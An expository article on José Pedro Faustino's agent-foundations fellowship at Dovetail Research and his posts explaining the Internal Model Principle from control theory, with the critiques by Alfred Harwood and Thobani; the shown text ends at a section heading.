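# José Pedro Faustino's fellowship at Dovetail Research and his work with Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood

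## Dovetail's first fellowship and Faustino's place in it, 2024–2025

José Pedro Faustino was an undergraduate at the University of São Paulo when he joined the first research fellowship at Dovetail, a small group led by the independent researcher Alex Altair. Dovetail works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, how they represent the world and what this implies for AI safety. Faustino's main known output from the fellowship is two expository posts on the discussion site LessWrong, from February and April 2025, about a theorem from control theory called the Internal Model Principle. According to the theorem, under certain conditions a perfect controller (a system that keeps something else in a desired state) contains a model of its environment. Alfred Harwood, who also worked at Dovetail, separately explained the same theorem and criticised it.

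### Agents, their insides and what selects them

In this literature, an agent is roughly a mind that tries to make the things it wants happen. Some researchers think that AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, cannot succeed until someone clears up basic confusions about such minds. Others, as LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* notes, prefer more practical approaches. Wentworth (2022) admits in *Why Agent Foundations?* that the research involves what sound like "weird pseudophilosophical questions", such as how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. For example, a robot mapping a building from inside might have far too little memory to hold every detail of the building, which includes the robot itself. A theory of agents ought to explain which details the robot can leave out.

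Much of Dovetail's work starts from the narrower question of whether a system that reliably gets the results an agent would get must also be built like an agent inside. This is the agent-like structure problem. In *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, Faustino (2025) puts it in terms of a policy, meaning a rule that turns observations into actions. The question is then whether a policy that robustly steers the world from a wide range of states into a small set of them has agent structure and, if not always, in which environments it does. Agent structure informally means an internal model and a search process.

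The standard counterexample is a lookup table, such as a game-playing program that is only a list pairing every possible position with the best move. It plays perfectly without modelling or searching for anything. Any theorem that infers agent structure from good behaviour therefore needs an extra assumption that rules out lookup tables.

Altair has proposed a loose formalism for the problem, which Faustino summarises. Run every policy π from some class in every environment from another class, and score how well each one does. Then assign each policy a degree of agent structure, s(π), between 0 and 1. The hoped-for theorem would have the form

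s(π) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε depends on things like the number of parameters, the length of training and the measured performance, and goes to zero in some limit. With ε = 1 the inequality holds for every policy and carries no information, so all the content is in how ε shrinks. A lookup table would break the inequality for any small ε, because its performance is excellent and its s(π) is presumably close to zero.

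One natural filter is size. If an environment offers ten possible observations at each step, a table covering every twenty-step history needs 10²⁰ rows, while a program that computes the right moves might fit on a page. Harwood took up this idea in a February 2025 post, *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. According to the post's opening, as given in Dovetail's list *Our Writings*, implementing a table with enough entries intuitively takes a longer program than "just" computing the function. A cap on program length would then exclude the table from the class and leave the policies that compute their moves.

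The kind of result Altair wants is called a selection theorem, meaning any theorem about which kinds of agent a broad class of environments will favour. LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* adds that such a theorem need not mention selection. It may only describe what the best strategies have in common, on the assumption that evolution, markets or training will tend to find them. It also need not describe the whole agent. For example, one argument concludes that agents with internal state will look like a group of subagents with several goals, who reach a compromise that cannot be improved for one goal without loss to another. Any strategy without that form does strictly worse than some other available strategy. The argument does not establish whether the agent has a model of the world.

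The Dovetail fellows were most interested in world models. In *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, Dalcy (2024) explains a theorem that an agent that keeps getting good outcomes while its environment changes in many different ways must have learned the environment's causes. This line of research has continued elsewhere. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that acting competently under uncertainty requires some internal structure. If the agent sees everything relevant, one can approximately recover from the agent how actions change the world. When part of the world is hidden, the agent needs a memory that works something like a set of beliefs.

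### What Dovetail is betting on

Dovetail's stated mission is to help humanity get safely through the creation of powerful AI. According to *Our research agenda*, it aims to do this by helping researchers become less confused about AI and helping the field of agent foundations settle on a framework.

One of Dovetail's bets is that many parts of the arguments that AI poses an existential risk can become mathematical theorems, which would guide engineers and make it easier for companies and governments to coordinate. The arguments are currently conceptual, and in Dovetail's view they give little precise guidance on how to proceed safely, other than not to proceed. Dovetail distinguishes this work from "provably safe" AI and from the formal verification of software, neither of which it pursues.

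The other bet is about architecture. Dovetail expects a few general properties to account for much of the difference between safe and dangerous AI systems, such as how strongly a system optimizes, whether it optimizes only within a limited domain, and how close its design is to that of an ideal agent. It also expects mathematics to be a more efficient way to understand those properties than experiments on existing models, and the conclusions to apply to the systems that society builds. The last of these three expectations looks the most open to doubt. Altair described his own research in 2024 as purely mathematical, with no machine learning in it as such, so the link from theorems to working systems had yet to be shown.

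This agenda is poor evidence of what Faustino thinks. Altair explains in *About this wiki* that he wrote all of it himself when the wiki began, using "we" for ideas he wanted in the background of the group's research, and that other people at Dovetail have their own beliefs and priorities. The agenda's problems also have no agreed criteria for success, because finding the right definitions is part of the work, so it is hard to say what a three-month fellowship should have produced.

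### The fellowship on offer

Altair advertised the fellowship on 21 September 2024, before the group had a name. He had received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-run future, and wanted to pay someone to do research with him. The baseline was three months of remote work at $25 an hour for 20 hours a week, with two to five meetings a week and a write-up at the end, but all of this was negotiable. Altair compared the pay to a graduate student's and thought of the position as something like an extended work trial.

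Applicants had a twenty-minute conversation and an hour-long interview, then wrote a project proposal, for which Altair paid $200, and discussed it in a second hour-long interview. Altair suggested four sample projects. One was to extend an information theory theorem by Touchette and Lloyd to several time steps. Another was to review the literature comparing utility functions with the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The other two built on the Internal Model Principle. One was to rework it for controllers that regulate the outside world, and the other was to show that approximate regulation requires an approximate model. Faustino's later subject was already on Altair's list, but it is unknown whether he chose it from there.

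### The fellowship as it went

On 14 March 2025, Altair (2025) wrote in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that fourteen people had applied, and that he had interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth fellow joined automatically from a project Altair had led at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers do safety research in teams. Some of the rejected applicants knew too little mathematics, or so much that Altair could not help them. Others had interests too far from his, or were applying to anything that mentioned AI.

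The grant was for $60,000. By mid-February about $24,000 had gone to the four fellows, which at $25 an hour is about 960 hours of work, or an average of 240 each. That was less than Altair had planned for, so more money remained for an extension. Smaller costs included $2,600 for a website and $800 for graphic design. Altair also tried to hire contractors to write proofs of the Internal Model Principle and a related theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, but dropped the idea when it seemed likely to cost far more than it was worth.

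The group met weekly, kept up a busy chat server and read papers and textbooks together. Altair had let the fellows work on whatever interested them most, and each had a separate project. According to the retrospective, this meant that the fellows collaborated less and that Altair was less useful to each of them, because he could not follow four technical projects at once. He thought some fellows would have been equally happy with a different project, in which case he could have had people work on the same one. He also wished he had asked them to present their work to one another a few weeks in, because the weekly meetings were mostly check-ins.

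No papers came out of the first term. Altair said, "I don't think we got any results yet," though he also listed two posts with original results, which he called small. He said that projects of similar length at other programmes do lead to papers, but that most of those centre on an experiment, and one can train and analyse a small model in three months whatever the outcome. Agent foundations seems to take longer. Altair also put some of the blame on his own skill, and was open to the argument that aiming harder at papers would bring more results.

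Preparation time probably explains more than any of this. When Altair advertised the fellowship, he recalled that his camp participants had needed about six weeks to get up to speed on the agent structure problem. By March 2025 he said it took about three months to bring people in, which was the whole length of the first term. By that estimate, the sensible test of the fellowship was the extension Altair announced, which the retrospective gives as four months in the main text and three in a footnote.

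He also defended the time that fellows spent on explanatory posts. He thought most research is badly explained, partly because academic incentives favour papers that are hard to read and partly because being good at getting results has little to do with being good at communicating them. Newcomers have to work through the papers anyway, and writing an explanation shows them exactly where their understanding stops. It also gives them practice for explaining their own results later. Altair conceded that a good explainer takes a long time to write and arguably displaces new research, but he judged the trade worthwhile so far. He counted four explainers, two posts with results and two opinion pieces, so explainers made up half of the fellows' output.

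Which eight posts he meant has to be inferred from the bylines and *Our Writings*. The explainers appear to be two posts by Dalcy on the causal-models theorem, Faustino's first post, and Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), about a 1970 paper in which Conant and Ashby claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The results appear to be *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* and Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which covers a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment. The opinion pieces appear to be a dialogue about how an AI's concepts might be put together and an essay arguing that minds converge on the same concepts because the minds are alike, and that the structure of the world plays almost no part.

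### Faustino and the other fellows

Dovetail's *Contributors* page lists four people besides Altair: Faustino, Harwood, Dalcy Ku and Daniel C. They were very likely the four paid fellows, since the number matches and all four published posts with a notice that they wrote them during the fellowship. In his announcement of *Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion* (2025), Altair also promises talks by "the fellows and I", and the schedule includes Dalcy, Daniel C and Faustino, whose subject was agent structure. Harwood is the most likely to have come from the camp project, since he took part in AI Safety Camp in January 2024 and became interested in agent foundations there. If so, Faustino was one of the three fellows Altair picked from the fourteen applicants.

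Harwood had finished a physics PhD at University College London on feedback loops in quantum mechanics, Daniel C was taking a master's in applied mathematics at Imperial College London, and Dalcy was an undergraduate at Harvard. According to Dovetail, Faustino focused on mathematics and computer science and had done undergraduate research on partial differential equations. He was keen on "pretty much anything that involves math and proving theorems".

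José Pedro Faustino described himself more fully in an introduction to LessWrong's readers. He was 23 and due to graduate in July from what he called a weird interdisciplinary degree. The first two years covered mathematics, physics, computer science, chemistry and biology. He chose his own subjects for the next two, including measure theory, optimization, decision theory and Bayesian inference, which are good preparation for Altair's problems because those draw on probability, measure theory and dynamical systems.

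He had come to AI safety in 2022 through Condor Camp, which introduces Brazilian students to the field and to effective altruism. More camps and conferences followed, and he started a university group. A grant paid for him to study a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and he then built and taught CondorXL, a deep learning course for former Condor Camp students. So he came to Dovetail with some experience in practical machine learning and teaching, though he had always preferred theoretical research.

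Faustino wrote the introduction sometime between the autumn of 2024 and 8 February 2025, because he said he had "recently started" Altair's fellowship and was still working on a post about the Internal Model Principle, which came out on that February date. He expected to finish his degree in July, so he almost certainly meant July 2025.

The post was *Distilling the Internal Model Principle*. Faustino was the sole author of both it and its sequel of 30 April, though he often writes "we" in them, as mathematicians do. He thanked Altair, Harwood and Dalcy for comments on the first post and nobody on the second. Harwood (2025), in *The Internal Model Principle*, thanked "Alex, Dalcy, and Jose" for reading the draft, and he also thanked "Jose" in his explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem. Faustino and Harwood therefore read each other's drafts on closely related subjects, but no post from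 the fellowship lists Faustino as a coauthor with either Harwood or Altair.

These are the fellowship posts that name Faustino. The dates of Harwood's two posts are estimates based on their positions in Dovetail's list, which runs from newest to oldest.

| Post | Date | Faustino's role |
|---|---|---|
| *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood) | Late 2024, before 14 December | Thanked for comments |
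| *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* | 8 February 2025 | Sole author |
| *Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion* (Altair) | 15 February 2025 | Listed as a speaker |
| *The Internal Model Principle* (Harwood) | Between 8 February and 30 April 2025 | Thanked for comments |
| *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* | 30 April 2025 | Sole author |

Several of the other posts do not mention Faustino. Harwood thanked only Altair for comments on the generalized Good Regulator Theorem, and Dalcy thanked Altair, Harwood and Daniel C in an illustrated summary. Daniel C led the dialogue on concepts, *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, and Dalcy and Harwood asked the questions. It came out on the same day as Faustino's first post, but he does not speak in it, and the acknowledgements name Dalcy, Altair and Harwood.

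## Faustino's first post: a simplified Internal Model Principle

Faustino's post of 8 February 2025 builds a simplified version of the Internal Model Principle from scratch, using little more than sets and functions. He expected a careful reader with high-school mathematics to be able to follow it. About a year later, the post had 21 points and no comments on LessWrong. The most useful criticism of it is Faustino's own, at the end of the post.

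### Where the principle comes from

The principle grew out of a fact about engineering. Suppose a car's cruise control sets the extra engine power in proportion to how far the car is below its target speed. On a steady uphill slope the car always needs extra power, but this rule supplies it only when the car is too slow, so the car settles a little below the target. Reacting more strongly to the error shrinks this gap but doesn't close it. The usual remedy is an integrator, which adds up the error over time. Once the error reaches zero, the integrator keeps supplying the power it has built up, so the car can hold exactly the target speed.

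An integrator that receives no error keeps its value, as a constant target does. In this limited sense, it contains a model of the signal it tracks. The Toronto control theorist W. M. Wonham gives this familiar example in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018). In general, the controller has to model the process that generates the signals it tracks, which Wonham calls the exosystem, or "outside world".

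*The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) covers linear systems with several inputs and outputs. Wonham proved a version for abstract automata in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976). These automata move from state to state by a fixed rule and need not be linear. Faustino worked from the abstract version in the first chapter of Wonham and Cai's textbook *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2019).

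Wonham's 2018 note splits the principle into two claims. The first is that a controller with feedback that regulates perfectly must contain an internal model. The second is that a controller that still regulates perfectly under perturbations to the system's parameters must have both feedback and an internal model. Faustino's post builds towards the first claim, which assumes feedback.

Dovetail thinks that many existing theorems in other fields could be read as theorems about agents, or extended into them. The Internal Model Principle, from control theory, interested the group because it already draws a conclusion about what is inside a system from the system's good performance. Harwood wanted to know whether it counts as a selection theorem, though he complained in *The Internal Model Principle* that its usual statement is "one of those sentences where every word needs a footnote". Wonham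 compared the principle with ideas about the mind, citing the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who described the nervous system as a machine that models external events to predict them, and the river pilot who taught Mark Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head. But Wonham wrote that the principle as it stands crudely represents only a primitive kind of intelligence, and leaves learning and adaptation open.

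### One AI watching another

Faustino presents the theorem as a problem in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that are too capable for people to check directly. He imagines that people have a very powerful AI they do not understand and a friendly AI they do. If the friendly AI faithfully tracks the powerful one, they can learn about the powerful AI by studying the friendly one. He warns readers not to get too caught up in the analogy, because real systems may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

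Let X be the set of states the powerful AI can be in, such as recharging or learning. The update rule α: X → X gives the next state, so an AI that starts in state x goes on to α(x), then α(α(x)), and so on. Time is discrete and the updates are deterministic. The friendly AI is the controller, with its own set of states X_C. The observation map γ: X → X_C gives the controller's state for each state of the powerful AI. Faustino also assumes that every controller state equals γ(x) for some x in X. This loses no generality, since one can delete any controller state that never occurs.

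In this setup, γ(x) is both the controller's observation and its state, so the controller has no memory apart from its current observation.

Faustino wants a controller that would pass through the right states if it ran on its own, so its current state must determine its next one. A controller that just copied each new observation could keep up with the powerful AI, as a thermometer follows the temperature, but it would not meet this requirement. A thermometer cut off from the air can't be used to predict the temperature in an hour.

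### Information as a way of dividing things up

To state this precisely, Faustino needs a way to describe how much an observation reveals. He borrows an example from Wonham and Cai, an ideal voltmeter that displays two decimal places. A reading of 1.23 volts means that the true voltage is between 1.225 and 1.235, and all the voltages in that range look the same on the display. The voltmeter in effect divides the possible voltages into intervals 0.01 volts long. A meter with three decimal places would divide them into intervals a tenth as long.

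Every function divides up its inputs like this. The kernel of a function f is the set of pairs of inputs to which f gives the same output:

ker f = {(x, y) : f(x) = f(y)}.

The kernel is an equivalence relation, so it sorts the inputs into separate groups, or cells. Two inputs are in the same cell exactly when f gives them the same output. The name comes from linear algebra, where the kernel is the set of vectors that a map sends to zero.

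A function with a smaller kernel preserves more information about its input, because fewer different inputs share an output. The smallest possible kernel contains only the pairs (x, x). Faustino writes it ⊥, pronounced "bottom". If ker f = ⊥, then f is one-to-one, so anyone who knows the output can work out the input.

### The feedback condition

The requirement that the controller's present state fixes its next one now becomes

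ker γ ⊆ ker(γ∘α),

where γ∘α means "apply α, then γ". In words, if two states of the powerful AI look the same to the controller now, they still look the same one step later.

Faustino explains the name by saying that the controller's state feeds back into the controller to produce the next state. Wonham's reason is instead that an ordinary regulator feeds back the error, so outside signals drive the controller only when there is an error, and it runs on its own while regulation is perfect. Wonham therefore imposes the condition only on a target set of states, usually those with no error. Faustino's simplified version has no errors or target set, so he has to impose the condition on every state in X.

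The condition is enough to construct a rule for the controller. Take any controller state c. Some state x of the powerful AI has γ(x) = c, so define

α_C(c) = γ(α(x)).

There may be many such x, but the choice makes no difference. If γ(x) = γ(y), feedback guarantees that γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)), and both choices give the same answer. The definition then gives, for every x,

α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)), or α_C∘γ = γ∘α.

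Letting the powerful AI move and then observing it gives the same controller state as observing it first and then letting the controller move. This is the only rule for which this holds, because any two rules that satisfied the equation would agree on γ(x) for every x, and every controller state is γ(x) for some x.

The converse also holds. If a rule α_C with this property exists, two states with the same observation must have the same next observation, which is the feedback condition. So this half of the theorem mostly restates its assumption. It also allows some very poor models. If the friendly AI watches through a broken camera that always shows black, it has only one state, the feedback condition holds whatever the powerful AI does, and α_C maps that state to itself.

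In Faustino's own, less extreme example, a robot walks along the integers, moving one step right each time, so α(n) = n + 1. The controller sees only whether the robot's position is even or odd. Two positions with the same parity still have the same parity after a step, so feedback holds. The rule α_C switches between "even" and "odd". This is correct, but it leaves out the robot's direction, and a robot walking left would produce the same controller.

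### The observability condition

To rule out such cases, Faustino considers everything the controller will ever observe when the powerful AI starts in state x:

γ(x), γ(α(x)), γ(α²(x)), …

where α² means α applied twice. Observability requires that no two different starting states produce the same sequence. In terms of kernels, two states give the same observation after n steps when the pair is in ker(γ∘αⁿ), and they give the same observation at every step when the pair is in all of these kernels at once. The condition is therefore

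⋂ ker(γ∘αⁿ) = ⊥,

with the intersection taken over n = 0, 1, 2, and so on. Each step supplies another way of dividing up X, and laying them over one another gives finer and finer cells. Observability means that the cells finally shrink to single states. Harwood, who follows the wording of the 1976 paper, calls the same requirement detectability, and he refers readers who want the formal details to Faustino's post.

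The walking robot fails this test. Starting at 0 and starting at 2 both give the same endless sequence of even, odd, even, odd, so waiting longer won't distinguish them.

### The theorem and its proof

Faustino then states the simplified theorem. If feedback holds, there is exactly one rule α_C with α_C∘γ = γ∘α. If observability also holds, γ is one-to-one and the controller is a perfect copy of the powerful AI.

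The construction of α_C above already proves the first part. For the second, suppose two states x and y give the same observation after k steps. Then αᵏ(x) and αᵏ(y) look the same to the controller, and by feedback so do the states that follow them. This means that ker(γ∘αᵏ) ⊆ ker(γ∘αᵏ⁺¹) for every k, and the kernels form a chain:

ker γ ⊆ ker(γ∘α) ⊆ ker(γ∘α²) ⊆ …

The argument applies feedback to the later states αᵏ(x) and αᵏ(y), so feedback must hold at those states. This is automatic in the simplified version, but Faustino points it out because it isn't guaranteed in the general theorem, where feedback holds only on part of X.

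The smallest set in the chain is ker γ, so the intersection of the chain is ker γ. By observability, that intersection is ⊥, so ker γ = ⊥ and γ is one-to-one.

The proof is short when put in words. Feedback means that states that look alike now will look alike forever. Observability means that two different states can't look alike forever, so they can't look alike now.

Since γ also reaches every controller state, it pairs each controller state with exactly one state of the powerful AI, and α_C moves the controller's states just as α moves the powerful AI's. The two systems are therefore isomorphic, meaning they are the same except for how their states are labeled.

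### A system that reveals everything and predicts nothing

Faustino illustrates observability with the doubling map, which takes a number x from 0 up to (but not including) 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left. For example, 0.101 becomes 1.01, and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.01. Each step therefore deletes the first digit after the point. If the controller observes only that first digit at each step, it observes the digits of the starting number in order and eventually reaches any given digit.

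Some numbers have two binary expansions. One half is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…, so its first digit can be 1 or 0. The post does not address this, but excluding expansions that end in an endless run of 1s easily fixes it. Observability then holds, because two different numbers differ in some digit and the controller will reach that digit. Faustino says that the starting state is uniquely determined after enough steps, which is slightly too strong here. Finitely many steps are enough to distinguish any two given numbers, but identifying one number among all the others can take the entire infinite sequence.

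The example fails the feedback condition, which the post does not check. The decimal numbers 0.1 and 0.3 are both below one half, so their first binary digit is 0. Doubling gives 0.2, whose first binary digit is still 0, and 0.6, whose first binary digit is 1. Since the same first digit can lead to different digits one step later, no rule α_C can exist. A longer memory would not help, because the next digit can be 0 or 1 however many digits the controller has already seen. Observability lets someone work out where a system started, but that may not help them predict where it goes next.

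### Why the simplified version is too strong

The theorem shows that feedback and observability together make γ one-to-one. Conversely, if γ is one-to-one, observability holds because different states already look different at the start, and feedback holds because only identical states look alike. So the two assumptions together amount to what Faustino calls perfect information, meaning that a single observation is enough to reconstruct the exact state of the powerful AI.

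He recognises that this is a serious weakness. He writes that it would be more interesting if a system with less than perfect information could still develop a faithful internal model. This seems right, since a controller that can see everything has much less need of a model. Suppose the powerful AI cycles through recharging, learning and acting, and the controller sees only whether the AI is recharging. Observability holds, because the three starting points give three different sequences of observations, but the feedback condition fails, because "not recharging" sometimes leads to "recharging" and sometimes does not. A controller with a counter could predict every observation, but the simplified setup doesn't allow one, because the controller's state is only its latest observation.

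Perfect information also requires X and X_C to be the same size. If the powerful AI has a trillion possible states, the friendly AI must also have exactly a trillion, whereas Faustino would expect the weaker system to have fewer. The robot mapping a building too big for its memory could not meet that requirement.

He is less worried about treating time as a series of steps, because real computers are finite and discrete, and discrete models often work well for continuous processes too. Determinism troubles him more because, although it might suit an AI that was just a huge calculator with fixed weights, he is unsure what to do about one that acts under uncertainty.

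The simplified version also contains no regulation. The controller does not act on anything, and no state counts as better than another, so the theorem cannot yet show that doing a job well requires a model. Faustino ends by proposing that the controller run on its own only while the system is in a certain set of states, and that it observe a world the powerful AI acts on rather than observing the AI directly. He takes up the general theorem in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, where γ no longer has to be one-to-one on all of X.

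## Faustino's second post, Harwood's account and the objections

Faustino's second post generalizes the simplified theorem by adding a world that contains both the controller and its environment, and a set of states that count as good. This version makes it easier to see how far the principle is from what Dovetail wanted.

### A world with good states

The motivating example is a chemical plant that must stay at a constant temperature while the weather changes. A controller runs the heaters and air conditioning. If it measured the outside temperature and then reacted, it would always be a little late. Faustino is interested in a controller that adjusts at the same moment the weather changes, without using any information from outside.

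X is now the set of states of the whole world, with update rule α. The environment has its own states X_E and update rule α_E, and nothing else influences it. As before, γ gives the controller's state for each state of the world. K is the set of good states, such as those in which the plant has the right temperature.

An environment state is only part of a world state, so Faustino needs a way to place the environment inside the world. He assumes a one-to-one function ι: X_E → X with

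ι(α_E(e)) = α(ι(e)).

In words, ι assigns one complete world state to each environment state, and the assigned states follow one another just as the environment's states do. These world states form the set Ẽ, and a world that starts in Ẽ never leaves it.

The regulation condition is Ẽ ⊆ K, so every picked state is good. The feedback condition is the same as in the first post, but applies only to pairs of states in K. Faustino wants to allow for a controller that needs information from the environment at first but not after settling down.

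### Three conclusions

The first conclusion is that exactly one rule α_C for the controller satisfies α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K. The proof is the same as before, except that every controller state must now occur in some good state. Faustino first defines X_C more loosely, as γ(X), but lists the stronger requirement later.

The world may leave K, so this equation guarantees only one correct step from a good state. The second conclusion is that the equation holds on Ẽ and continues to hold there forever. Faustino compares a controller that meets the conditions to a dog that runs to where a beetle will be, rather than to where it was.

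The third conclusion is that if observability holds on Ẽ, then γ is one-to-one on Ẽ. Faustino calls this faithful modelling. The chain argument from the first post still works because the world stays in Ẽ, so feedback applies at every step.

The controller therefore needs at least as many states as the environment. Different environment states go to different world states under ι, and those go to different controller states under γ, so |X_E| ≤ |X_C|. The simplified theorem required the controller to match the whole observed system exactly, but here the controller can have spare states, and γ can send different world states outside Ẽ to the same controller state. A robot with too little memory for its building still can't model it, unless someone describes the building more coarsely. But a coarse description can omit something that matters. If the environment's states record only temperature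 and pressure, a controller can model them perfectly and still run the plant badly because the water supply is dirty.

The controller also still needs perfect information, though now only on Ẽ.

### A target on a ring of squares

Faustino's worked example has a target and an agent on a ring of N squares. For N = 5, the squares can be numbered 0 to 4, with (t, a) giving the positions of the target and the agent. The target moves one square right at every step. The agent moves right if it is on the target's square and otherwise stays put. The good states are those with t = a. The controller's state is a, and ι(t) = (t, t).

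From target 0 and agent 3, the world goes through

(0, 3) → (1, 3) → (2, 3) → (3, 3) → (4, 4) → (0, 0).

Faustino describes the agent as pursuing the target, but it really waits for the target to come round.

Feedback fails on the world as a whole. In both (0, 3) and (3, 3) the agent is at 3, but one step later it is still at 3 in the first case and at 4 in the second. Only (3, 3) is in K, however, and within K the agent's position always fixes its next one:

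α_C(a) = a + 1 (mod 5).

The "internal model" is a counter that goes from 0 to 4 and starts again. Faustino gives a formula with two cases, in which the agent stays put if the target is elsewhere. This formula can't be a rule for α_C, because α_C receives only the agent's position.

His argument for observability also has a gap. He derives it from feedback, regulation and the fact that the world never leaves Ẽ, but these show only that later observations add nothing to the first. A controller stuck in a single state would satisfy all three conditions and fail observability. Observability does hold here, though, because the agent's position equals the target's in Ẽ and the first observation therefore distinguishes all five states.

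### Harwood's explanation

Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* covers the same theorem with less notation and without needing an embedding. Harwood starts from a set of good states that the world never leaves, which serves the same purpose as Ẽ, and shows that γ is one-to-one on that set.

Harwood also treats the assumptions differently. For Faustino, observability is a condition that a system may or may not meet. Harwood explains it as a labelling rule, under which two starting states count as one if they lead the controller through the same sequence forever. The walking robot in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* fails observability. Under Harwood's rule, all the even positions merge into one state and all the odd ones into another, and the controller becomes a perfect model of a two-state world.

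This makes the condition easy to meet, since one can redescribe the world until it holds. But the broken camera that always shows black then meets it too, because the redescription merges every state of the world into one. Harwood concedes in a footnote that some systems, though not all, collapse in this way.

Harwood originally wrote the joint states as a list of matched pairs, (s₁, w₁), (s₂, w₂) and so on, with s for the environment and w for the controller. He corrected this after a reader asked whether the states could form a cycle or merge. He replied that both can happen, and that a finite world must eventually cycle, as the ring does every five steps. Two joint states can also share an environment state and differ only in the controller. The theorem therefore matches the controller with the joint world. Matching it with the environment alone requires something more, which ι provides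 in Faustino's version.

### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

Another reader of *The Internal Model Principle* thought the theorem sounded "extremely trivial" and broke it into three steps. First, the world is deterministic, so its present state fixes its whole future. Second, the world's trajectory corresponds to the controller's by detectability, or observability. Third, the controller's trajectory corresponds to its present state by autonomy. So the world's state corresponds to the controller's state. On the ring, (3, 3) fixes the agent's sequence 3, 4, 0, 1, 2, and so does the agent's position 3.

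Harwood replied, "That sounds about right." According to Harwood, Wonham adds the claim that these assumptions hold naturally when a real controller is doing its job.

The charge would be weak if the conclusion only followed from the assumptions, as it does in every valid proof, but on Ẽ, as in the simplified theorem, the assumptions also follow from the conclusion. The theorem's interest therefore depends almost entirely on whether real controllers meet the conditions. Harwood has doubts about this too, since in many control systems the error gets small without ever reaching zero.

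Faustino wrote that it was really hard to come up with non-trivial examples, especially ones with both feedback and observability, and he asked readers to send him some. The cruise control with an integrator seems to be one. The integrator keeps its value when there is no error, so feedback holds. Different slopes need different stored values, so observability holds too. The model is simple, because a steady slope doesn't change, but the car does use it to hold its speed.

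### What the conditions leave out

Harwood published his criticisms on 17 May 2025 in *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, again thanking Faustino for comments. He, Altair and Faustino had been wondering whether small changes could turn the principle into a theorem that an optimizer must contain a world model. Harwood accepts the proof and likes that the controller mirrors how the environment changes, which the Good Regulator Theorem does not require.

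His seven proposals overlap, as he admits:

1. Let the controller respond to the world even in good states.
2. Require a causal link between the world and the model.
3. Make the conditions harder to satisfy.
4. Show that the controller models bad states as well as good ones.
5. Bring in optimization, the process of getting from bad states to good ones.
6. Bring in randomness.
7. Give the controller explicit actions.

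A small change to the ring shows why several of these matter. Suppose the agent steps right every time, whether or not the target is with it. From (0, 3) it stays three squares ahead and never meets the target. But nothing inside K has changed, so all the conditions still hold and the theorem yields the same counter. It therefore gives the same model for an agent that reaches its goal from every start and one that succeeds only if it starts at the goal.

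Harwood illustrates the missing causal link with two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each models the other in the principle's sense, but smashing one with a hammer doesn't affect the other. The agent that always steps right is like one of these clocks, because it keeps walking even if someone moves the target back two squares. Faustino's original agent stops and waits, but it does so outside K, where the theorem doesn't apply.

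Faustino had worried about determinism in the first post. His partial answer now was that the theorem concerns systems that have settled, and he expects many of those to be at least approximately deterministic. On the ring, though, even a little randomness can make feedback fail. Suppose the target occasionally stays where it is for a step. From (3, 3) the agent moves to 4 and the target stays at 3. The agent then waits until the target catches up, so it is never more than one square ahead. That looks like good regulation, but K must include the states where the agent is one ahead for it to count. Then (2, 3) and (3, 3) are both good, and the agent stays at 3 in the first and moves to 4 in the second. Feedback fails because the agent waits when it is ahead, which is how it stays close to the target.

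One could try treating small errors as zero. Harwood suspects this fails in chaotic systems, and the doubling map from Faustino's first post supports him, because an error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 in eight steps.

Faustino also objects that the controller is "not properly an agent", because it doesn't act on its environment. On the ring, the target moves right whatever the agent does. He compares this to a self-driving car whose position doesn't affect the state of the road.

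### A rock that models the waves

Harwood realised halfway through writing that his third proposal repeated an objection already in the philosophical literature. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that the principle's definition of a model is far too permissive. Researchers in psychology and robotics had cited the principle as proof that good control requires an internal model, but Thobani thinks it provides no evidence for this.

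Thobani's first counterexample is a bicycle's suspension on ground that gradually levels out. Each height of the ground gives the spring a different length, and that length stops changing once the ground is flat. The conditions hold, but the spring only follows the ground it is on, and nobody could remove it and use it to simulate the path ahead.

Requiring that the environment stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect could rule out the spring, but not Thobani's example of a radioactive rock on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. The first wave throws the rock far up the beach if it is high, or drags it to the seabed if it is low, and no later wave moves it. The rock's location therefore depends on whether the first wave was high or low, and its radioactive decay serves as a clock, so the two together determine whether the current wave is high or low. If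 we group the rock's states by the wave they occur with, the groups alternate exactly as the waves do, so the rock models the sea by the principle's definition.

Thobani argues that a person couldn't use the rock to predict the waves, because the clock never repeats a state, so each group is infinitely large and nobody could store the list of its members. This argument is weaker in Harwood's retelling, where the clock shows only whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. Each group then has just two states, which a person could easily learn. But the main objection still applies, because the rock itself doesn't use the correspondence for anything. Thobani thinks a genuine model needs a user who predicts things in the world from it and succeeds at some task partly because of those predictions.

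The agent on the ring probably fails this test. Its counter is just its own position, and while it is with the target the right move is the same on every square, so it would do equally well without this information. The cruise control does better, since the stored value sets the engine power. Thobani allows for such cases, but the objection is that the theorem doesn't distinguish them from the rock.

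### A Bayesian reading

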